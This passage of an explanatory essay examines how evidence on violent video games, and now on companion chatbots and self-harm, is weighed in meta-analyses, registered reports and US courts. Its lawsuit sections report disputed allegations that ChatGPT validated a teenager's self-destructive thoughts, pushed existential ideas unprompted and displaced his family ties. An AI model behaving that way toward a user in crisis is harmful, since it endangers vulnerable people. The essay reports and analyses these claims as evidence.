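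Drummond's team gave each study up to six points, including one for a standard measure of aggression, one for official ratings of the games' violence and one for publishing a plan in advance. The ten samples with three or more points had an average effect of 0.012 (−0.010 to 0.034). The average was 0.026 for studies with a standard measure and 0.113 for the others. We would expect this difference if researchers with flexible measures had picked the results they liked. But some of the measures that earned points were designed to detect serious behaviour problems, and a game could make a boy shove his classmates more without changing his score on them.

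The team also had a stake in the scoring, because Ferguson had led the only two studies with published plans. The comparison of studies scoring above and below three points was exploratory. In one of the planned analyses, studies with more control variables did not find significantly smaller effects, which goes against an argument sceptics often make.

### Which controls to accept

The choice of controls can make a large difference in a single study. Suppose that being male correlates at 0.4 with playing violent games and at 0.25 with aggression, and that violent gaming and aggression correlate at 0.2. Controlling for sex reduces the last figure to

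(0.2 − 0.4 × 0.25) / √((1 − 0.4²)(1 − 0.25²)) = 0.11.

Hardly anyone would object to controlling for a child's sex, because games don't determine it. Controlling for friends' behaviour is harder to justify, since games might have changed it. Patti Valkenburg, a communication researcher, criticised Ferguson's 2015 meta-analysis for relying on controlled estimates. One difficulty is that each study controls for different things, so the average mixes answers to different questions. *Angry Birds, Angry Children, and Angry Meta-Analysts*, a reanalysis of Ferguson's data, defended pooling such estimates, provided that the controls represent similar things.

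Estimates with more controls are usually smaller. Anderson's side tended to prefer estimates with fewer controls, and Ferguson's side preferred those with more. Medicine has had the same problem, and *Vibration of effects from diverse inclusion/exclusion criteria and analytical choices* reports that probably the first widely known medical meta-analyses came from opposing teams in the 1970s, who reached opposite conclusions on whether steroids cause stomach and intestinal bleeding.

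### Does an r below 0.1 matter?

Drummond and colleagues decided in advance to treat any r below 0.10 as too small to support a meaningful link. They admitted that this cutoff was debatable; one reviewer of their paper wanted about 0.04 and another about 0.2. They argued mainly that poor measures, careless answers and participants who guess the purpose of a study can easily produce a correlation of 0.05.

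The usual reply is that small effects matter when millions of people are exposed. We can test this with a rough calculation. An r of 0.06 corresponds to a d of 0.12. Suppose that aggression follows a bell curve, that the most aggressive 1% of teenagers commit a serious assault each year, and that violent games shift every player up the curve by 0.12 standard deviations. The share of players who commit a serious assault each year would then rise from 1% to 1.37%, which is 37,000 more teenagers among ten million players.

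The argument's arithmetic is right, and in a population this large an r of 0.06 would be far from trivial if it were entirely causal. But the size of the population is not evidence that the effect exists, and the calculation also multiplies any bias by ten million. If confounding and poor measurement accounted for 0.05 of the 0.06, the true number would be about 5,500, and if they accounted for all of it, the number would be zero. The calculation also assumes that games increase assault as much as they increase questionnaire scores, which nobody has shown.

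A fixed correlation threshold of 0.10 would be far too high for studies of chatbots and suicide. The invented chatbot that doubled a rare risk produced a correlation of only about 0.004, and it would have to multiply the risk about 200 times to reach 0.10. Chatbot researchers should report how many extra people were harmed per 10,000 users, and separately assess whether bias could explain the difference.

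### A partial peace

In 2019 the statistician Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele, who helped devise the E-value, argued that the rival meta-analyses by Anderson, Ferguson and Prescott had more similar results than the dispute between the teams suggested. Each team had concentrated on the average effect and whether it was statistically significant. Mathur and VanderWeele instead estimated how much the true effects varied between studies and what share of them exceeded a given size. They concluded from all three meta-analyses that violent games nearly always increase aggression, but almost always by very little.

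We can apply the idea to data from the sceptics. Drummond and colleagues report an average effect of 0.073 across 20 samples of white young people, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.055. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 91% are above zero, 31% are above 0.10 and 1% are above 0.20. Both sides could accept this description of the studies.

It is less clear that the combined result describes what games do. If a flaw shared by all the studies had added 0.07 to each result, about half of the true effects would be below zero. Mathur and VanderWeele did not claim to have resolved such problems. Drummond and Sauer responded by comparing the effects to those found in research on psychic powers, and Mathur answered that psychic powers are much less plausible to begin with. By this reasoning, the same small correlation can be decent evidence for a likely claim and poor evidence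 for an outlandish one. That seems right, but it lets each side judge the evidence by what it already believed.

### A retraction and two resolutions

In 2012 Jodi Whitaker and Brad Bushman reported that people who had just played a violent shooting game with a pistol-shaped controller fired a realistic training gun at a mannequin more accurately than others, and hit its head about twice as often. Patrick Markey and Malte Elson later noticed irregularities in the data. The journal retracted the paper in January 2017 because the original records were no longer available and nobody could confirm the disputed values.

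The experiment measured aim rather than aggression, so losing it hardly affected the meta-analyses. But Markey and Elson found the problem only because they could examine the data, which nobody can do for most older studies. Drummond's team had similar trouble with Prescott's meta-analysis. The original data for one study were lost, and for several others they could not match the effect sizes that Prescott's team had used.

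In August 2015 the American Psychological Association adopted a resolution, based on a task force's review, that violent games increase aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings. The task force found too little research to say whether the games lead to criminal violence. More than 200 scholars objected, ZME Science reported, and Ferguson wrote the association an open letter. When Ferguson and two colleagues later tried to reproduce the task force's meta-analysis, they found that it included some studies without relevant data and left out many available ones.

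In March 2020, the association revised the resolution to describe a small but reliable link with outcomes such as yelling and pushing, and to warn against blaming games for violent crimes. This was an improvement, because "aggression" in the earlier version could suggest anything from a blast of loud noise to a shooting. Drummond and colleagues still wanted the association to be more open about how small the link was in follow-up studies. In January 2025, *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a review on a related subject, still called the debate between Anderson and Ferguson "unresolved".

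### Fixing the plan first

When a journal accepts a registered report, it agrees to publish the results whatever they are. That removes publication bias for the study, and fixing the analysis plan in advance removes much of the temptation to try several analyses. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

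The British survey by Przybylski and Weinstein was a registered report, so they fixed their measure of violent gaming in advance. They had seen the need for this in research on children in Singapore, where researchers had used the same data but measured violent gaming differently from paper to paper, combining three questions in one and four in another. In the British survey, teenagers named the games they played most, and a coder who didn't know the study's purpose looked up each game's official European rating.

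The null result is strong evidence against a correlation of 0.2, which the study was designed to detect. But with 1,004 teenagers the margin of error is about 0.06 either way, so a true correlation of 0.06 would have reached significance only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required about 2,200 teenagers. People who cite the study as proof that games have no effect are claiming more than it shows.

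According to Drummond and colleagues, most of the ten or twelve studies of violent games whose researchers had published their plans in advance had found no effect by 2020. Some of these studies were small, but most should still have found an effect if the estimates in Anderson's meta-analysis were accurate.

### Chatbot research could be biased both ways

In research on violent games, the result that excited journal editors was usually harm. Chatbot researchers can report two kinds of exciting result. Therapists and investors are interested in findings that a chatbot relieves loneliness, and journalists and legislators are interested in findings that it makes people suicidal, but hardly anyone is interested in findings that it made no difference.

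Suppose that a chatbot has no effect, that each study has 50 people per group, and that journals publish only significant results, in either direction. About half of the published studies would report a benefit, with an average d of 0.47, and half would report equally large harm. The overall average would correctly be zero, but the results would vary so widely that a reader might conclude that chatbots help some people and badly harm others. Real differences between users would produce a similar pattern. A funnel plot would be symmetrical, but with a hole in the middle.

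The two kinds of result may also appear in different journals. *Possible Biases of Researchers' Attitudes Toward Video Games* (Segev, Rovner and colleagues, 2016) classified 1,927 medical papers on games and found almost equal numbers with positive and negative attitudes, about 42% each. Papers in paediatrics were more often negative, and those in rehabilitation were much more often positive. A paediatrician studying aggression and a therapist using games to improve balance are asking different questions, so this difference need not be bias. But someone who read only one field's journals would get a lopsided picture. Publication bias can also affect claims of benefit. *Overestimation of Action-Game Training Effects* (Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) found that it had inflated estimates of the mental benefits of playing action games.

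Several habits from games research already appear in chatbot research. One is using very short scales. Folk and Dunn's evidence that chatbots make people feel more isolated came from one question, and a broader measure did not confirm it. Another is measuring many outcomes without naming the most important one in advance. Researchers could measure loneliness, mood, attachment, sleep, time with friends and self-esteem, then build the paper around whichever changed.

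Funding is another concern. OpenAI helped to run the largest trial of ChatGPT and emotional health, and few outsiders could have done it without the company. In 2017 a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found that studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often when the manufacturer paid for them. Social media researchers are now arguing about industry involvement. *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used* objects, among other things, that Meta helped to design one of three studies often cited as evidence that social media is harmless. Campaign groups that pay for research have interests too. Independence is easier to judge if a paper states who chose the outcomes, who held the data and who could have stopped publication.

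Dartmouth's *Analysis Links Violent Video Games to Increased Aggression* (2018) announced the result of Prescott's meta-analysis and quoted James Sargent, one of the researchers, as hoping it would make sceptics think again. The headline was accurate, but it did not indicate that the link was only 0.08. Chatbot studies often reach the news as soon as they appear online, before other researchers have checked them. A university press office could help by giving the size of the effect in the first paragraph and saying whether the study could show cause.

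### Meta-analyses of chatbots so far

No meta-analysis of companion chatbots and self-harm appears to exist. The broadest review of mental health harms, by Diel and colleagues, described its 119 articles without averaging their results, which was sensible given how much the articles differed.

Existing chatbot meta-analyses mostly combine trials of programs designed to treat depression or anxiety. In 2025 Feng and colleagues pooled 15 trials with 1,974 young people and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.61 standard deviations but had no clear effect on anxiety or stress. In 2024 Zhong and colleagues pooled 18 trials with 3,477 participants and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations. The products were similar, so such a large difference suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on which trials are included.

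Reviewers in this field usually look for publication bias with a funnel plot or a statistical test of its symmetry. With 15 or 18 trials, both methods have little chance of detecting moderate bias. Many outcomes in chatbot research have been measured in fewer than ten trials, and Cochrane advises against testing for asymmetry with so few. Correcting for publication bias also can't recover an outcome that researchers never recorded. If 15 trials measured depression and none measured self-harm, a meta-analysis could show a large benefit for depression and contain no information about the harm at issue in the lawsuits.

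### What to agree on before the results

Opponents in the dispute over violent games have mostly analysed each other's data after the studies were done, and they still do. In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) respond to Zhaojun Teng and Bushman, who reanalysed their study of Czech adolescents. The two teams disagree, for example, about whether to score a teenager's exposure by the most violent game or by the average of up to three games. Lacko and colleagues report that some results change with this choice, though none consistently supports the general aggression model. They also complain that the model's defenders can fit almost any result to it. Because the two sides agreed on neither the measure nor the prediction beforehand, the dispute can continue indefinitely.

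Researchers who disagree about whether chatbots cause self-harm could write a registered report together, perhaps for the trial of safeguards described earlier. This would make them commit to an analysis before seeing the results. They would name one main outcome and the smallest difference that matters, and each side would state in writing which result would change its mind. A statistician from neither side would hold the data and run the analysis. Hilgard once planned a joint replication with Douglas Gentile, who believes that violent games increase aggression, but it does not appear to have been published. A joint study may therefore need funding and a deadline as well as willing researchers.

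A journal can take months to approve the plan for a registered report, and by then the company may have replaced the chatbot. The plan should therefore specify the feature being tested, such as memory or the response to hints of suicide, and what the team will do if the model changes during the study. Recording which version answered each participant would let other researchers check whether the update affected the results.

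Pooling rare events from many small trials, as in the antidepressant analysis, works best with agreed outcomes. Every trial of a companion chatbot could include the same few measures:

- Episodes of self-harm since the last survey, with the same wording and the same definition.
- Thoughts of suicide, as a separate question, never merged into a depression score.
- One full loneliness scale, with no items dropped.
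- The number of people in each group who harmed themselves, died or could not be traced, even if it is zero.

The last item matters most. Combining trials will produce a false alarm if only those with high self-harm numbers report them, and it will hide a real danger if companies leave those trials out.

Researchers can tell which studies are missing only if a register listed the studies before they began. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues used the US Food and Drug Administration's records of 74 antidepressant trials to check what had been published. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when 51% had. Turner's team could count the missing trials because they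 had the agency's list. With a funnel plot, they could only have suspected that some were missing.

Chatbot researchers can already list their studies in public registers, but companies don't have to list the experiments they run on their own users. These experiments are probably the largest source of unpublished evidence on the subject. A company that tries a warmer or more cautious version on a random tenth of its customers has run a trial far bigger than any in the journals, and outsiders may never learn of it. A law could require companies to register any such test that might affect users in distress, with its size, dates and main outcome, and to publish the result within a year.

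## What a single death, a chat log and a court can establish

Bereaved families have already sued, and courts can't wait for the large studies that researchers would like to run. A jury may have to decide whether a chatbot caused a particular teenager's death.

American courts divide causation into two questions. General causation is whether a product can cause a kind of harm in a population or some part of it. Specific causation is whether it caused a particular person's harm. Someone who sues over a drug or a chemical normally has to establish both. Randomized trials and follow-up studies bear almost entirely on general causation. Suppose a flawless trial found that 150 chatbot users harmed themselves, compared with 100 people in an equally large group without chatbots. This would show that chatbots can cause self-harm, but not which of the 150 would have been safe without them.

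### What a chat log records

A full chat log contains every word that the user and the chatbot wrote, usually with the time. Researchers who studied violent games and television had no comparable record. When a boy who played violent games attacked someone, nobody could reconstruct everything he had seen on screen in the preceding months, or what he had thought about it. A chat log can show whether the user wrote about suicide in the first week or only after months of nightly conversation, which is useful evidence about reverse causation. It can also show who raised the subject and whether the replies became more dangerous as the conversation went on.

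In a San Francisco lawsuit, Charbel Habib, a civil engineer from Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. According to the complaint, as reported in The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), ChatGPT began introducing existential ideas unprompted after Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib says that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Anyone with the full log can check who used those words first and who kept returning to them, but not what Mathias would have done if he had met the same ideas only in the book.

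A log also leaves out most of a person's life, including what they said to friends and how they slept. Some users write things in a role-play that they don't mean. After a death, dark messages look like warnings, although many living people have written similar ones. Comparing the log with those of people who wrote much the same things and survived would help. If the survivors had received equally bad replies from the chatbot just as often, the replies in the log would seem less likely to have caused the death.

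### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In the lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine brought over the death of their son Adam, the two sides describe his conversations with ChatGPT very differently. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) quotes both. The parents allege that ChatGPT became Adam's "closest confidant", validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts" and worked to displace his connections with his family. OpenAI disputes what caused his death and points to problems he already had. It says that ChatGPT refused to answer many of his questions about self-harm and directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines, people he trusted and other help.

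Both descriptions could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and agree with a despairing thought in the next. The 100 referrals are hard to interpret without knowing how often Adam wrote about suicide and what ChatGPT wrote the rest of the time. They help OpenAI answer the charge that it had no safeguards, but a jury might also conclude that the software had detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. The number of referrals is weak evidence of what would have happened without ChatGPT.

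If Adam had thought about suicide before he ever used ChatGPT, it did not give him the idea, but it could still have been a cause of his death, just as rain and worn tyres can both cause the same crash. The burden of proof is on his parents, so they need evidence of what would probably have happened without his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't have to prove that he would have died anyway. Evidence that he confided in his family during earlier crises but stopped once he had ChatGPT, for example, would support his parents' case.

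### News reports as warnings

Most people learn about such deaths from the news. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) studied this coverage in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*. They searched Google News and found 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases. They did not check whether the reports were true.

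Of the 61 articles in which the severity of the outcome could be coded, 35 (57%) reported a suicide and 12 (20%) a psychiatric hospitalisation. Among articles about minors, 19 of 21 described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. These figures count articles rather than people, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. A teenager who becomes withdrawn and then recovers also seldom makes the news, so the figures don't show that chatbots are usually fatal to the minors they harm.

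Of the 61 articles, 45 attributed the harm to the AI system's behaviour. More than half relied on chat logs or screenshots, and only one cited police or medical documents. Journalists therefore usually had some evidence of what the chatbot wrote but hardly any independent evidence of the person's medical history, which they would need to judge whether something else was responsible. To their credit, they used "alleged" more often than any other word about causes.

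These reports are still worth taking seriously because, as Chung and colleagues point out, severe or unusual harms often come to light through case reports before anyone has done a formal study. Drug regulators collect such reports for this reason. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia noticed that babies with severe limb malformations had mothers who had taken the sedative thalidomide during pregnancy. The malformations were so rare that a handful of cases was enough to raise suspicion about the drug. Suicide is much more common. We would expect roughly 2,000 ChatGPT users a week to die by suicide even if the product had no effect, so 36 cases, or even several hundred, can't show that it raises the risk.

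Case reports are more informative about harms that can go away than about deaths. If a patient gets a rash from a drug, loses it after stopping and gets it again after restarting, the drug is probably responsible. A doctor might see the same pattern in someone whose delusions fade without a chatbot and return with it, though nobody should restart the chatbot as a test. For deaths, case reports are mainly useful for suggesting what to study, such as whether safeguards fail in very long conversations. A reporting system for chatbots could make case reports more useful by collecting the medical history, chat log and product version in every case.

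### Violent games at the Supreme Court

In 2005 California banned the sale of the most violent video games to minors. The games industry challenged the law, and in 2011 the US Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. Because the law restricted speech, California had to show that violent games were a real problem and that the restriction was necessary to solve it. The state relied mainly on research by Craig Anderson and others.

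Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that the studies "do not prove that violent video games cause minors to act aggressively" and that nearly all of them showed only correlation. He dismissed the result of the noise-blast experiments as children "making louder noises" for a few minutes after playing. He also noted that Anderson had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, which California had no plans to restrict.

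California argued that when studies conflict, a legislature may make its own prediction. The Court disagreed, holding that the state had to prove harm and bear the risk of uncertainty. Inconclusive research was therefore enough for California to lose, though the majority did not find that violent games were harmless. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, listed many studies in an appendix and thought judges should defer to elected legislators when experts disagree.

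### Eleven experts on social media

In September 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court considered similar research for a different purpose in *Social Media Cases* (2025). Young people and their parents had sued Meta, Google and the owners of TikTok and Snapchat, alleging that the design of their platforms had harmed users' mental health. The companies asked her to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation.

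The standard comes from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, a 2012 California Supreme Court decision. A judge must exclude an expert opinion if it rests on material that experts can't reasonably rely on, if the material the expert used doesn't support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative. But the judge may not choose between competing experts or settle scientific controversies.

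Kuhl relied heavily on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a man sued over the death of his father, who had developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after years of exposure to diesel exhaust at work. The trial judge had excluded the son's experts because no study had linked that cancer to diesel exhaust. The appeal court reversed this decision. It held that experts may draw their own conclusion from the available evidence even if no published study or official agency has reached it, because otherwise the first victims of a new hazard could never have their claims heard.

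The social media companies preferred a 2023 decision about Onglyza, a diabetes drug. In that case, the courts excluded the testimony of an expert who had blamed the drug for heart failure based on one trial, although the researchers who ran it had warned that the result might be a false positive. He had also failed to consider other human studies that found no such link. Kuhl thought most of the social media experts had done better, because they had reviewed many studies of different kinds.

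| Expert | Ruling | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cingel, Lembke, Christakis, Mojtabai, Telzer and Twenge | May testify | The companies had not shown that their methods were unreliable |
| Goldfield and Bagot | May testify about harm, but not about what the companies knew or intended | No expertise in the companies' knowledge or intentions |
| Bejar, a former Meta engineer | May testify that design features encourage excessive use, but not that they cause mental illness | Not qualified to give an opinion on mental illness |
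| Rubaek, a Danish psychologist | May not testify about general causation | No thorough review of the research and no reliable method |
| Murray | No separate ruling | The ruling lists no individual motion against him |

The exclusion of Lotte Rubaek matters most for the chatbot cases. She leads a team that treats young people who self-harm, and she had advised Meta on suicide and self-injury. Kuhl accepted that Rubaek could diagnose a patient and discuss what had contributed to that patient's injury. But Kuhl did not accept that treating patients had given Rubaek a reliable way to tell whether notifications or other design features cause self-harm in general. A psychiatrist who has treated several people after crises involving chatbots could face the same problem.

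Dimitri Christakis, a paediatrician, cited a federal survey in which high school students who used social media frequently were 21% more likely to have seriously considered suicide. He admitted that sadness might lead to social media use instead, but thought it more likely that each made the other worse. Kuhl considered reverse causation a matter for cross-examination and let him testify.

Some of the reasoning in the ruling is weaker as science than as law. Kuhl accepted that many studies with limitations can together support a conclusion that none supports alone. But as with meta-analyses, adding studies doesn't help if they all share a flaw, such as failing to rule out reverse causation. She also thought that studies that ignored what teenagers were viewing suggested that the harm came from design rather than content, but such studies can't separate the two. Kuhl was deciding only whether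 a jury could hear the experts, though, and the companies were free to make these objections at trial.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

A 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. brought the first of the Los Angeles cases to reach a jury. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. In March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

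Under California law, something is a substantial factor if a reasonable person would think it contributed more than trivially to the harm. The jury could therefore accept that K.G.M. had other troubles and still find the companies liable.

In June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from K.G.M.'s lawyers, quotes the judge's finding that the evidence was "sufficient" for the jury to conclude that Instagram's design was a substantial factor. This means a reasonable jury could have reached that conclusion, although another might not have. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled the second Los Angeles case during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only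 defendant.

### When is a cause more likely than not?

In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Lawyers sometimes use a risk ratio (RR) to turn evidence about a group into a probability for one person. Return to the trial with 150 episodes of self-harm among users and 100 without chatbots. The RR is 1.5, and 50 of the 150 episodes are extra. If we know nothing else about one of the 150 people, the chance that the chatbot was responsible is 50/150, or one in three. In general, if the risk without the product is p, the risk with it is RR × p, and the extra share is

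probability of causation = (RR × p − p) / (RR × p) = (RR − 1) / RR.

At an RR of 2 this is 50%, so some courts have treated an RR above 2 as meeting the standard of "more likely than not". In 1995 a federal appeals court required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. The table applies the formula to three real results, as if each association were entirely causal.

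| Association | Risk ratio | Probability of causation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent social media use and seriously considering suicide, in the survey Christakis cited | 1.21 | 17% |
| Antidepressants and suicidal thoughts or behaviour in young people | 1.95 | 49% |
| Smoking and lung cancer, in an early study | 10.7 | 91% |

A strict rule based on this formula can have odd results. If a product has an RR of 1.5 and 300 users are harmed, the product caused about 100 of those injuries, but every lawsuit would fail because the probability that it caused any particular injury is only a third. If the RR is 3, the product caused about 200 of the 300 injuries, but the company would have to pay for all of them.

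The formula can also understate causation, as Sander Greenland and James Robins argued in 1988. Suppose 100 of the 150 users who harmed themselves in the trial would have done so that year anyway, but the chatbot brought it forward from October to March for 40 of them. The chatbot then contributed to 90 of the 150 episodes, or 60%, although the formula still gives 33%. A court would normally treat bringing a death forward as causing it. The formula also misses harm that benefits to other users cancel out in the RR, so even a chatbot that saves lives on average could have caused a particular death. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in 2000 that, even without confounding, the formula gives only the minimum probability that the chatbot caused the harm. For a rare outcome, the true probability could be anywhere from that minimum to 100%.

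A probability of causation somewhere between 17% and 100% doesn't by itself help a family in court, because they must show that it is more than 50%. They need evidence about the individual, and a chat log could be very useful. Suppose that one in ten users in crisis gets dangerous replies, that these replies triple the risk of self-harm, and that the other users are unaffected. The RR for all users in crisis is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and the probability of causation is 17%. For someone whose log contains dangerous replies, the RR is 3 and the probability is 67%. But no study has yet established whether dangerous replies raise the risk, or by how much.

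*Garner* suggests that California courts don't require a doubled risk before an expert may testify. One expert in the case estimated that the father's exposure would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people. About 2% of Americans develop non-Hodgkin's lymphoma during their lives. Even if every extra cancer were non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, the formula would give only about 13% to 16%. The appeal court still allowed the expert to testify that diesel exhaust was more likely than not a cause.

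### The chatbot lawsuits so far

In January 2026, news outlets reported that Character.AI, its two co-founders and Google were likely to settle several lawsuits over minors' suicides, including one filed by Megan Garcia. A settlement would spare the families a trial but leave the causal question undecided. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity.

The largest group of cases is now in San Francisco, where Judge Ethan Schulman is handling lawsuits against OpenAI together. In July, Swift (2026) reported about two dozen lawsuits in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, and lawyers expected at least 50. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal. The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the amount of harm, because law firms advertise for clients and ChatGPT has gained users. Eight state attorneys general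 sued OpenAI separately in October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, but they coordinated their complaints and shared the same lawyers.

One dispute in San Francisco is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If so, OpenAI would be protected from strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defect even if it was not careless. Either way, the families would have to prove causation. That may be harder than in the social media cases, because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act that breaks the chain of causation, though there are exceptions.

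No court appears to have ruled yet on whether to admit causation experts in a lawsuit over a chatbot and self-harm. Kuhl's ruling doesn't bind Schulman, but *Garner* will help the families, because it allows an expert to go further than the published research. An expert could disagree with the *International AI Safety Report*, which found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. OpenAI could reply that there are too few good studies to support a reliable opinion, and cite the Onglyza decision. Federal judges may be stricter. In 2023 one excluded all the plaintiffs' experts who linked paracetamol in pregnancy with autism and ADHD, partly because they had combined several disorders in one analysis. An expert who combined loneliness, depression and suicide in a chatbot case might face the same objection.

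### How much proof is enough?

A civil jury has to give an answer, and a wrong verdict is about equally bad for either side, so a probability just above 50% is enough. Scientists can leave a question open, and they usually want several consistent studies and good reasons to reject rival explanations before they answer it, because other researchers will build on a false finding. The usual 5% threshold for statistical significance isn't comparable with a jury's 50%. It limits how often a test finds an effect when none exists, and doesn't mean that scientists need to be 95% sure.

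A verdict in the Raines' case against OpenAI, whichever side won, would therefore not settle whether chatbots cause suicide in general or whether ChatGPT is safe. Another jury could hear different experts and decide the other way. A jury can still legitimately find against a company before scientists agree, because jurors decide a different question.

Lawmakers can sometimes act on less evidence than a jury needs. The US Food and Drug Administration required its warning on antidepressants although the risk ratio in the pooled trials was just below 2. Most safety rules for ordinary products need only a reasonable basis, but a law that restricts speech may have to pass the test that California failed in 2011. Courts have not settled which standard applies to chatbots. In Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage. Calvert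 believes the First Amendment protects it. If higher courts agree with Calvert, a ban on companion chatbots for teenagers might need proof of harm that nobody has yet.

Even where the law allows a measure, the evidence needed to justify it depends on how much harm it would do if it were a mistake. Suppose legislators think there is a 20% chance that companion chatbots increase self-harm among teenagers, a 30% chance that they reduce it, and a 50% chance that they make no difference. Suppose also that a ban would prevent 1,000 episodes a year if chatbots are harmful and cause 600 if they are helpful. The ban's expected benefit is 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 600 = 20 episodes prevented a year, which would become a loss if the chance that chatbots help were 35%. A safeguard that prevented 500 episodes a year if chatbots are harmful, and did no damage otherwise, would prevent an expected 100. On these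 numbers, legislators would have a good case for the safeguard and almost none for the ban.
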